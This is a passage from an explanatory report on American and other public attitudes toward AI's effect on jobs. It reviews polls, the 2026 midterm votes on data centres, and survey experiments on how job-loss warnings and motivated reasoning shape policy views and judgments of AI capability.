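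They sorted the answers with *latent class analysis*, a statistical method that looks for hidden groups of people who tend to give the same combination of answers. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and a computer searches for the group sizes, and the probability of each answer within each group, that make the real responses most likely. The method doesn't require anyone's age, income or party. As an invented example, suppose there are two groups of equal size. Members of the first have an 80% chance of saying that AI will replace workers and a 70% chance of saying that it will lower wages, while members of the second have a 20% chance of each. A member of the first group then has a 56% chance (0.8 × 0.7) of giving both answers, and a member of the second has a 4% chance. Someone who gives both therefore has a 93% chance of belonging to the first group.

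The method produced four groups, which Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, calls Complementers, who see AI as a tool that makes workers more capable; Substituters, who expect it to replace them; Skeptics, who doubt its promised effects; and Uncertains, who do not know. The last two are hard to separate. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, which describes Magistro's follow-up project, defines Skeptics as people who lack decisive views.

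Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers preferred help for workers who have to adapt, such as retraining and wage insurance. Taxes on automation appeal mostly to the left and limits on immigration mostly to the right, so a politician of either American party could appeal to the fear of replacement. Dolan (2026) emphasises this risk in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* and notes that the groups already matched existing party divisions.

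People who saw AI as a threat to workers tended to think it would harm consumers too. This makes it hard to isolate job fear as a motive, because for many people it is part of a wider belief that companies will gain from AI at everybody else's expense. The survey is also three years old and dates from when Republicans were still the more worried party. Magistro plans four more surveys over 18 months to see how the beliefs change.

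*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared the views of 1,100 local politicians in Canada with those of 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly thought AI would help workers and favoured long-term policies. The constituents were more likely to expect it to replace workers and wanted protection from immediate harm. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the make-up of the two groups.

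### The midterm elections of November 2026

Reporters disagreed about AI's part in the elections. Curi (2026), in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, described a revolt against the technology industry and its billionaires. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal in which 1% of respondents said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option.

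Voters did turn against data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, passing 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them and defeating 13 that would have helped to build them. Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) show that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republican voters did not want a data centre in their area either.

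The 1% and the "more than half" are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions. When asked for the one thing that decided their vote, voters overwhelmingly name the cost of living. When asked directly about data centres, the same voters can say that these mattered too. Someone angry about an electricity bill could name prices in the first poll and still say in the second that data centres mattered.

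The results for individual candidates are weaker evidence. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points to Democrats who took a hard line on data centres and won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day had records as AI "boosters". That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If nearly nine in ten House Republicans were boosters, losses unrelated to AI would have produced a similar figure.

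The votes on data centres do not show that people fear for their jobs either. In Quinnipiac's poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Of the supporters, 77% gave job creation as a reason. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But the pollsters offered opponents only those three reasons, so none could say that AI takes people's work. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, heard focus group participants call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks general anxiety about AI affects how people see the buildings, though he does not regard their complaints about water and electricity as irrational.

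### Bills, distrust and children

Electricity bills can explain much of the opposition to data centres. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% supported a data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Higher electricity costs were the biggest concern for 29% of respondents, and job loss for 21%. Bills can explain much less of the hostility to AI in general, because Pew recorded the big jump in concern in 2023, well before data centres became an election issue.

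Distrust of the companies fits that earlier timing better. Persily traces the hostility partly to people's experience of social media, which began long before ChatGPT. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of people trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use AI, the lowest figure for any institution, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate this distrust. Voters in Cygnal's poll placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on.

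The writer Jasmine Sun uses the term "AI populism" for the view that AI is a project of out-of-touch billionaires, whatever its merits as a tool. The blogger precariatmusings (2026), in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, doubts that most people have such a developed view but agrees that they are angry at elites. Sun includes layoffs among the aims that AI populists attribute to billionaires, so on her account fear for jobs is one form of distrust of billionaires. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) supports this link, reporting that large majorities of the 2,064 adults in its May poll thought AI companies wanted power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers.

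Americans' expectations about the economy support the same conclusion. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October index of 7,300 adults in which people who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 points. Those who did not expect it to create more jobs outnumbered those who did by about 30 points. Many of these people evidently think AI will work well enough to make the country richer, but dislike it anyway.

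New laws to protect children from AI have at least as much public support as new laws on AI and jobs. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in six mostly Republican states. About 80% nationally wanted Congress to hold AI companies liable for harm to children, and 76% wanted employers to report layoffs that AI had caused. Among parents, 39% worried about how technology was changing childhood and 38% about what AI would do to their children's job prospects. For many parents, then, fears about jobs and fears about children overlap.

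Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment that randomly varied what respondents read about a candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters were more likely to support candidates who favoured making AI companies liable for harm to children. None of the candidates took a position on jobs, so the experiment cannot show whether jobs or harm to children matters more to voters.

Other worries have little to do with work or children. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) found that majorities expected AI to put their personal information at risk. Linley Sanders (2026) of the Associated Press reports that many workers who do not use AI prefer to work without it, object on ethical grounds or worry about privacy. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron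 Theusch, a lorry driver in Minnesota, told reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries, and then brought up the killer robots in *The Terminator*.

### What a poll cannot show about cause

When people who fear for jobs are also hostile to AI, the fear may have caused the hostility. Or the hostility may have come first, since someone who dislikes AI for other reasons will readily agree that it destroys jobs. It is also possible that something else caused both.

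If distrust of big companies caused both fear for jobs and hostility to AI, job fear could look like a strong cause of the hostility even if it had no effect. In an imaginary country of 100 people, 60 distrust big companies, and among them 80% dislike AI and 80% expect it to destroy jobs. Among the 40 who trust the companies, both figures are 20%. Within each group, people who expect job losses are no more or less likely to dislike AI than people who don't. A poll of the whole country would still find that 40 of the 56 people who expect job losses dislike AI (71%), compared with 16 of the other 44 (36%).

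The pollster could discover this by also asking about trust and comparing people with similar levels of it. But there may always be another cause that nobody asked about. CBS News found, for example, that people who doubted the government would ensure appropriate use of AI were especially likely to expect job losses. That may be because they distrust institutions in general, because expecting job losses makes them impatient with the government, or because they follow gloomy news about both.

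Asking people for their reasons does not solve the problem, because they may not know them, and a list of answers can suggest reasons they had not thought of. Repeated polls, like Pew's, usually show how a whole population has changed, not which individuals changed their minds first. A survey that returned to the same people could show whether their fear for jobs rose before their hostility did. Even then, a common cause, such as a run of alarming headlines, could explain both. To rule that out, a researcher would have to decide at random who reads the headlines.

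## Whether warnings of job loss change what people want from government

In a *survey experiment*, researchers randomly choose which participants read a warning about jobs. This makes the groups similar, on average, in age, income, politics and distrust of big companies, so if the people who read the warning give different answers, the warning is the likely reason. Economists and political scientists have run several such experiments on automation since 2019. Most tested the common theory that people who fear losing their jobs will want the state to insure them.

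A warning of job loss may change the policies people want by making them more worried. Warnings often raised worry about the country's jobs and sometimes increased a general wish for politicians to do something, but they seldom changed support for particular policies such as retraining or a basic income.

### News about one's own job

The clearest effect on policy views came from an experiment about workers' own occupations. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) surveyed 4,284 American workers in March and April 2022. They asked how likely each worker was to lose their job or fail to find one within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was about 35%. About 18% of workers saw no risk, and 3% were certain it would happen.

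Half the workers went straight on to questions about policy. The others first saw a percentage for their occupation beside the guess they had just made, in red if it was higher than the guess and in green if it was lower. The percentage was the average answer that workers in similar jobs had given to the same question in 2020, not an estimate based on studying the technology. Golin and Rauh told some people that it came from workers like them, and others that it came from economists at Oxford, who had analysed the 2020 survey. Naming one source rather than the other made no clear difference.

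A warehouse worker who saw a risk of 45% received bad news if she had guessed 10% and good news if she had guessed 80%, a difference of 35 points either way. Golin and Rauh then asked six questions about redistribution and combined the answers into one score. The questions covered topics such as the right level of income tax, a tax on income from robots, the length of unemployment benefits and the size of a basic income.

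People who saw a figure up to 50 points above their guess scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than people who saw no figure. Those who saw one at least 50 points above it scored 0.34 higher. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and an increase of 0.34 would move a person in the middle of a line of 100 people past about 13 of them. Good news had no systematic effect. Across everyone, 100 points of bad news raised the score by 0.22, with a margin of error that runs from almost nothing to 0.43. (That is the estimate in the results table; the paper's discussion gives it as 0.34.)

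The people given the worst news wanted average income tax to be four percentage points higher. They also seemed to want a basic income more than twice as large, but Golin and Rauh analysed the logarithm of the payment, which gives great weight to a move from nothing to something. If one person in ten had gone from wanting no basic income to wanting $1,000 a month, and nobody else had changed their answer, the analysis would have shown the average payment doubling.

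Bad news led workers to look to the state and to other workers for protection. It also made them more likely to say they would join a union, by 9.3 points for the worst news, but not more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

The experiment also suggests how much ordinary polls can exaggerate the effect of fear. Among workers who saw no figure, those who felt no risk wanted an average income tax below 15%, while those certain of losing their job wanted about a third of income taxed. Yet for every 100 points by which the figure shown exceeded a worker's own guess, the preferred rate rose by only about two points. Other differences between fearful and confident workers probably explain part of this gap, and another part may come from workers who did not fully believe the figure. Someone who guessed 10% and saw 45% may have raised her estimate only to 15%, in which case the experiment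 understates the effect of accepting the higher risk.

Learning about the risk to one's own job does not always change policy views. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) reviews an earlier experiment in which Zhang told Americans how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation. The participants changed their opinion of the threat to American jobs, but not their views on redistribution, immigration or trade.

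A demonstration may affect people differently from a statistic. Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers a video of a language model performing their most frequent work task. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for policies that restrict the technology, such as an automation tax or AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In another experiment that Ladreit describes, Wu similarly found that news stories about layoffs increased demand for limits on companies' use of new technology. A worker who has just watched a program do her most common task may want the government to stop her employer from buying it, and think less about how she would support herself if she lost her job.

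Policy views can also change without any increase in fear. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 working-age British adults and gave some of them direct experience of generative AI. Those people did not feel more at risk, and they liked the technology better than the others did, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy. People who find a tool impressive may conclude that it will change society a great deal and that others will need help, even if they feel safe themselves.

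### News about the country's jobs

In August and September 2022, Ladreit gave 2,977 American adults a short article, written like a newspaper story, about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its staff. One group read that machines would take over part of the production. The control group read about the same layoffs without learning the cause. A third group first learned that the World Bank rated the American government among the most effective in the world, then read the version about machines.

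People who read about machines became gloomier about technology's effect on American jobs, but not on their own. Their support for retraining and financial help was almost identical to the control group's, differing by 0.002 standard deviations with a margin of error of about 0.08. Support for taxing and regulating firms did not change detectably, nor did support for tariffs and limits on immigration. The lesson about effective government also made little difference.

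The story made some readers more sympathetic to employers. In the control group, 35.7% thought firms were justified in replacing people with robots that do better work at lower cost, and the share was 4.2 points higher among people who had read about the machines. Readers did not find it more unfair for workers to lose their jobs to machines than to an unnamed cause.

In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) tried reassurance instead. They surveyed 5,147 people in the American and German workforces in February and March 2019. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and only about a tenth expected it to lower unemployment. One group read that new technology does not necessarily reduce employment, illustrated by a study of 17 rich countries in which robots had left total hours of work unchanged. Another group read that robots had shifted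 work from less skilled to more skilled people.

The reassuring text lowered concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, and this effect persisted among American participants four weeks later. The text about skills had little effect, probably because around 90% of people already expected automation to hurt some groups more than others.

The policy results do not fit the common theory well. Concern about unemployment fell mostly among people who had been pessimistic about technology before the survey, but their policy views did not change. After reading the text, people who had been optimistic wanted less government intervention, and people who had been neutral wanted slightly more. Optimists may take steady employment as proof that markets adjust, while neutral readers may notice for the first time that the government has something to manage.

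Menon and Zhang tested whether a threat feels more serious when it is expected sooner. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and the fourth read no forecast. According to the study's abstract, in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts increased concern about technological unemployment, but not support for any of the policies.

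Only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than the others, but it is also possible that the forecasts had nearly the same effect and only one reached significance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a difference between two groups had to exceed about 0.11 standard deviations to be significant. An increase in worry of 0.12 from the 2060 forecast would then have been significant, while an increase of 0.10 from the 2026 forecast would not. The university's news release adds to the doubt, because it reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which conflicts with the abstract.

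### Political speeches

Voters mostly hear about jobs from politicians and the news, and seldom receive a personal estimate of risk. Battiston and colleagues therefore wrote speeches for an imaginary politician and tested them on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to protect workers and to promote the technology. The control group read no speech.

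Afterwards, participants said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and why. They could also sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three speeches. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
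| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |

The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention to about 71%. The effect was largest in Italy, at nearly 11 points, and in Germany it was too small to distinguish from chance. The speech raised concern about jobs most among people who had been optimistic beforehand. None of the speeches changed people's estimates of their own chance of losing a job to technology, so readers were apparently thinking about the country rather than about themselves, a pattern political scientists call sociotropic when they see it in voters.

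When participants chose from a list of nine policies, the content of the speech mattered much less. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, for regulating or breaking up big technology companies, and for education. Since the optimistic and pessimistic speeches had the same effect, the forecast of job losses cannot be the reason. Perhaps reading any politician's speech on the subject was enough to make policies on it seem worthwhile. One exception was a tax on robots, which readers of the pessimistic speech supported significantly more than readers of the optimistic one.

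Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI makes people less willing to act on it, but their results support this only for the balanced and optimistic speeches. The optimistic speech seems to have reassured people who would otherwise have signed the pessimistic petition, and the balanced speech drew people away from the optimistic petition. The pessimistic speech, which is closest to what a campaigner against AI would say, did not make people less willing to act. Among participants over 65, it raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. The researchers examined many subgroups, so some large differences will appear by chance, but this one fits polls in which older Americans are among the most wary of AI.

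They also offer their findings as a reason why the main American, German and Italian parties hardly mentioned AI and automation in their Facebook posts and election programmes. They reason that politicians gain little from an issue on which most voters prefer a middle course. This explanation fits 2024 better than 2026, when American candidates campaigned against data centres and won.

Warnings of job loss may also affect how people regard democracy. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) reports a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI replaced labour were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology than those who thought it created jobs. In experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States, participants who read a scenario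 in which AI replaced human labour reported less trust in democracy, and less willingness to take part in decisions about AI, than those who read one in which it created jobs.

The published comparison is between the two scenarios, so the gloomy one may have lowered trust, the hopeful one may have raised it, or both. According to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, the researchers did not test why the scenarios had this effect. They recommend telling the public that democratic choices can still shape AI's effect on work.

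Their result seems to contradict the petition experiment, in which the hopeful speech reduced participation and the gloomy one did not. But the imaginary politician who gave the gloomy speech also promised to protect workers. A forecast of job losses may leave people more willing to act when it comes with a plan. Golin and Rauh gave workers bad news without a plan, and found weak evidence that it made them less likely to vote.

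### Why the results differ

The experiments asked different people to react to different news, and compared them with different groups.

| Experiment | Date | Subject of the text | What the comparison group read | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arntz and colleagues | Early 2019 | Robots and total employment | Nothing | Optimists wanted less intervention, neutral people slightly more |
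| Golin and Rauh | Spring 2022 | Risk in the reader's own occupation | Nothing | Bad news raised support for redistribution |
| Ladreit | Summer 2022 | Machines causing layoffs at one company | The same layoffs with no cause given | None detected |
| Menon and Zhang | March 2024 | Expert forecasts for many professions | Nothing | None detected |
| Battiston and colleagues | Autumn 2024 | Speeches about the whole economy | Nothing | Pessimism raised demand for intervention, but had little effect on most specific policies |

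In a later version of their paper, Golin and Rauh (2023) attribute the difference between their result and Ladreit's to whose job was at stake. They told workers about their own occupation, while Ladreit's story was about a company that most readers would never work for. Ladreit's data support this, because readers worried more about American jobs but not about their own. But the explanation does not fit every result. Zhang gave Americans personal information without changing their policy views, and the pessimistic speech in the three-country experiment raised demand for intervention without raising personal fear.

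How people respond to a warning of job loss also depends on what the survey asks. People can agree that politicians should intervene without committing to a tax or a programme, so those who want a tax on robots and those who want subsidies for retraining can both answer yes. A warning can therefore increase demand for government action without producing a majority for any particular policy.

Ladreit's comparison group had also read about people losing their jobs, so the experiment measured whether people want more help for workers displaced by machines than for workers displaced by an unnamed cause. It did not measure whether layoffs themselves make people want more help. Most readers evidently thought workers needed support either way. Close to 75% of the sample already backed retraining and financial help for displaced workers before reading anything, so a warning could persuade only the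 remaining quarter, who were probably the hardest to convince.

Ladreit's result and that of Golin and Rauh differ less than the headlines suggest. In Golin and Rauh's study, moderately bad news about people's own occupations raised their support for redistribution by 0.12 standard deviations. Ladreit's results do not rule out an effect of up to about 0.08 on support for social policies. The two studies asked about different policies, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but both are small.

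Credibility probably explains some of the variation too. About 87% of readers found Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg's texts trustworthy, and those texts cited a named study of events that had already happened. Menon and Zhang asked people to believe a forecast that experts disagree about. In 2024, few people would have had much reason to expect AI to replace nurses by 2026.

The five experiments in the table ended before December 2024, and Granulo, Raff and Fuchs published theirs early in 2026, so all of them predate most of the recent rise in concern among young Americans and most of the jump in Remote Labor Index scores. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg finished their main survey more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and the evidence they cited concerned factory robots.

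Repeating these experiments today could give larger or smaller effects. A warning might be more convincing to someone who has seen AI do part of her job. But most participants, including those in the control group, would already have heard the warning many times. If everyone already expects job losses, reading one more paragraph about them will change few minds, even if that expectation strongly influences what people want from government.

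### Retraining, robot taxes and basic income

Warnings rarely change which policies people prefer, but the surveys do show what those preferences are. After reading about layoffs, more of Ladreit's participants supported than opposed each of six policies. Retraining and financial help for displaced workers were the most popular. Between 25% and 35% of participants took no side on the others, which were regulation of firms, higher taxes on firms, tariffs and limits on immigration.

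Retraining also divides the parties less than most of the alternatives. Among people with similar backgrounds and beliefs, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on retraining was about a third as large as the gap on taxing firms, and a fifth as large as the gap on restricting immigration. Either party could therefore easily promise it. But the survey did not mention its cost, and support might fall if people had to give something up. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, workers learned that money for retraining would have to come out of other spending. They also showed little intention of retraining more when they received bad news about their own jobs.

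Among participants, 84% thought firms should definitely or probably be responsible for helping displaced workers, compared with more than 70% for the government, 64% for the workers themselves and 56% for charities and other civil society groups. This helps to explain the appeal of making employers or AI companies pay. But reading that machines had caused the layoffs did not make people hold firms more responsible, perhaps because so many already held them responsible.

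Support for these remedies also depends on what people think AI does to workers. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, the published version of the 2023 survey of Americans and Canadians, classed 37.5% of respondents as Substituters, who want to tax and regulate AI, and 33.5% as Complementers, who prefer to help workers adapt. The other 29% were sceptical or uncertain, so a policy that pleased only one of the two main groups would need some of their support to win a majority.

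A basic income is harder to win support for than retraining, since Americans prefer guaranteed jobs to guaranteed payments in Ramamurti's poll, and none of Menon and Zhang's forecasts raised support for a basic income. Golin and Rauh found that people wanted larger payments, but they had asked how large a basic income should be if it replaced all other transfer programmes. Respondents who named a large sum may have been trying to protect existing benefits and may not have wanted the replacement.

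Money may also not replace part of what people fear losing. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey in four countries, found that people who work mainly because they find the work itself rewarding viewed AI's effect on politics more negatively if they expected AI to harm jobs in their industry. Differences between people with different reasons for working were at least as large among high earners and office workers as among low earners and manual workers. The survey shows only that these attitudes are correlated. But if fear of losing meaningful work causes the negative views, cash payments would be a poor response, and limits on automation would be more appealing.

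Many people want protection from AI without giving up the technology. Of the participants in the three-country experiment who signed a petition, 52% chose the balanced one, which asked politicians to promote AI and protect workers from it. Another 36% chose the pessimistic petition and 12% the optimistic one.

### From survey answers to politics

Across Battiston and colleagues' whole sample, almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one on the website. The researchers could not link the signatures to the speeches people had read, so their finding that some speeches reduce participation rests on what people said they would do. Golin and Rauh's survey likewise recorded whether people said they would join a union, not whether they did.

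The effects of the speeches also faded. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again in December 2024 and January 2025, they found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. By then Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, which gave people other political news to think about. The reassurance in the 2019 experiment lasted at least four weeks, but that study's follow-up measured beliefs about jobs, not support for policies.

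A survey experiment usually delivers one message, once, from a source that participants have no strong feelings about. In a campaign, people hear competing messages for months, often from leaders they already trust or distrust. Wu's experiment suggests that this would matter, because news of automation affected Democrats and Republicans differently even though its average effect on support for limits on trade and immigration was zero. Although the effects in these experiments were small, a popular politician who took up the issue and kept raising it could still have a large effect.

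Politicians can also change what voters blame. In Ladreit's control group, people who said they had once lost a job to a robot or to foreign competition were more likely than others to support tariffs and limits on immigration. The difference disappeared among those who read that machines had caused the layoffs in the story. Di Tella and Rodrik found in an experiment that job losses from trade produced strong demand for protection from imports, while losses from automation had relatively small effects. Factory workers who lose their jobs to machines may therefore support tariffs if a candidate persuades them that foreigners are responsible. Office workers replaced by a chatbot would be harder to persuade, although a candidate could point to outsourcing.

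Reading about layoffs is also very different from living through them. People who lose their income, or watch their neighbours lose theirs, will not forget it in two months. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on how the public might respond to AI, points out that jobs could disappear while the economy grows rapidly and a small group becomes extremely rich. It compares this with the Industrial Revolution and with the surge of Chinese imports that closed many American factories. None of the texts in these experiments described that combination, and people might demand a share of the gains most strongly when they can see them.

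## Whether job fears and politics change what people think AI can do

Critics who accuse others of capability denial think people underrate AI because they distrust the companies, fear for jobs or dislike what would follow if the technology worked. But someone can underrate AI without any of these motives, for instance by judging it on a chatbot they last tried two years ago. To test whether the motives are the cause, researchers have to show people the same evidence about AI and vary only how welcome its conclusion is.

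### What motivated reasoning and solution aversion predict

People who engage in motivated reasoning still want to be right, but they usually check unwelcome evidence more carefully than welcome evidence. Suppose a translator reads one report of AI translating a contract well and another of AI doing it badly. She may search the first report for flaws and accept the second at once. Each step seems reasonable to her, but she ends up with a lower opinion of AI than the two reports justify.

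In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed that people often deny a problem because they dislike what others want to do about it. In their climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read the same scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then considered a remedy based on government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others a remedy based on the free market, such as new green technology. Only 22% of Republicans believed the forecast when it came with regulation, compared with 55% when it came with the market remedy. The type of remedy made no difference to Democrats' belief.

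Liberals did something similar on crime. Supporters of gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Each experiment had fewer than 200 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Solution aversion predicts that conservatives will doubt forecasts of mass automation more than socialists will when those forecasts come with a basic income or new taxes, so it gives little support to Kagan-Kans's complaint about the left. It could apply to the left if socialists disliked the remedy, such as a dividend that AI companies control.

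Republicans worried less than Democrats about AI and jobs in 2026, as solution aversion would predict. But in 2023 Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about AI in general, even though they were no more supportive of redistribution then.

If people who fear for their jobs look harder for faults in AI's work, they should rate it lower. But believing that AI is good at a job also causes fear, so an accountant who thinks AI can do her work will be more worried than a colleague who thinks it cannot. Among accountants as a group, fear may therefore go with higher ratings of AI, even if it lowers each person's rating a little. A poll cannot separate the two effects, and neither can an experiment that frightens people by showing them what AI can do. To separate them, researchers would need to change how much people have at stake without telling them anything new about AI.

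### Reading a table about AI

The most direct experiments on how people judge evidence of AI's performance come from Germany. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested 1,692 adults in one online study and 2,464 in another. Participants first answered questions about their feelings towards AI and whether the government should regulate it more strictly. They then saw a small table of invented results and had to say who had performed better. One version compared how well clerks and an AI system processed parking permits.

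| Who processed the applications | Satisfied applicants | Dissatisfied applicants | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI | 202 | 41 | 83% |

Participants did not see the last column. The clerks satisfied more applicants, but the AI satisfied a larger share and so did better. Other participants saw the results swapped, so the clerks did better. A comparison group saw the same numbers with the labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". The second study used tables about the safety of self-driving cars and predicting whether prisoners would reoffend.

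When the permit table had neutral labels, people's feelings about AI made no difference to how well they read it. When the labels mentioned AI, people were about 20 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to answer correctly if the right answer strongly suited their feelings, and more than 20 points less likely if it strongly conflicted with them. Hemesath and Tepe found much the same for self-driving cars. For reoffending, unwelcome results lowered accuracy but welcome results did not raise it.

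Political views mattered much less. People's wishes about regulation had a clear effect only in the prisoner example, where they lowered accuracy by up to 15 points, and the overall pattern varied little between left and right. However, Hemesath and Tepe relied on a single question about regulation because answers to the full set were not very consistent with one another. The effect was stronger when they used a different question from the set, so their main analysis may understate the role of politics.

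These experiments do concern capability, because participants judged how well a system had performed. But the systems were imaginary, and a person can misread a table about parking permits and still have an accurate view of what current AI can do. The bias also wasn't confined to critics of AI. Hemesath and Tepe's measure combines people who dislike AI and saw results in which it outperformed humans with people untroubled by AI who saw results in which humans did better.

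Some of the effect may come from guessing. Participants in the permit study were right only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. In a group of 100 people who distrust AI, 10 might work out the percentages and 90 might guess. With neutral labels, half the guessers would be right, giving 55 correct answers in total. If the labels mention AI and 70% of the guessers pick the clerks, there would be 37 correct answers when the AI did better and 73 when the clerks did. Each total is 18 points away from 55, which is close to the real gap, although nobody in the example twisted the evidence. The guessers ignored it and relied on what they already believed. The questions about feelings also covered whether AI makes errors, so they partly measured people's existing opinion of its ability.

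Hemesath and Tepe showed that disliking AI can affect how people read evidence about it. They did not ask whether participants feared for their jobs, so they did not show that economic fear causes the dislike.

### Identical work with different labels

Other researchers have shown people identical work but told them different things about who made it. People think worse of a message's sender if they learn that AI wrote it than if they believe the sender did. When nobody raises the possibility of AI, they judge senders of AI-written messages much as they judge people who wrote their own.

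Readers may apply this penalty even if they think AI writes well. They may think less of a friend who had a machine write an apology, however good the apology is. They may also reasonably suspect that AI text contains mistakes they have not noticed. The penalty supports the claim about job fears only if it grows with the threat to the reader's own livelihood.

An experimenter could test whether job fears lower people's ratings of AI by asking translators and nurses to mark the same translated letter out of ten, telling half of each group that AI had translated it. Suppose the nurses give it 7 when they think a person translated it and 6.5 when they think AI did, while the translators give it 7 and 5.5. The translators' penalty for AI is then 1.5 points, one more than the nurses'. That extra point might reflect fear for their jobs, but the translators might also know from experience that AI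 translations can contain errors that are hard to spot. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter would have to vary the threat itself, for example by telling some translators that a new contract protects their pay.

The experiments on messages varied the relationship between sender and reader, but they did not consider the reader's job or measure whether AI threatened it. They therefore cannot show whether workers who fear replacement rate AI's work lower than others do.

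### Unwelcome forecasts and exponential growth

Nathan Meikle, a business researcher, thought people might underrate AI because they are bad at imagining exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor each year. This explanation does not depend on politics, and he studied it alongside motivated reasoning. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018) reports six studies with Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

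He asked some of them to estimate, without a calculator, how much $1 in a bank would become if it doubled every year for 20 years. The answer is $1,048,576, but about 92% guessed too low, and the typical guess was off by about 98% of the true amount. Even at 10% interest over 40 years, which turns $1 into about $45, 79% guessed too low. *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, a University of Kansas news release about Meikle's later work, also gives too low a figure. It puts the result of doubling a penny 64 times at more than $184 billion, when the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

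Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, so a person who expects the next ten years to bring roughly as much change as the last ten will underrate future AI, whatever their views on labour. But Meikle's evidence that ordinary people underrate AI is mixed. In September 2017 he asked 213 people when computers would be able to do various tasks. The median guess for beating a professional at poker was 2020, though a program had done it earlier in 2017. The median guess for identifying types of cancer was 2030, while Meikle dated that achievement to 2016. His date is doubtful because it rested on IBM's Watson recommending the same treatments as doctors, not on it identifying cancers.

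In another study, Meikle asked members of the public when there would be an even chance of a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Their median answer was 2040, whereas AI experts who had answered the same question some years earlier had said 2045. Meikle had predicted that the public would be less optimistic than the experts.

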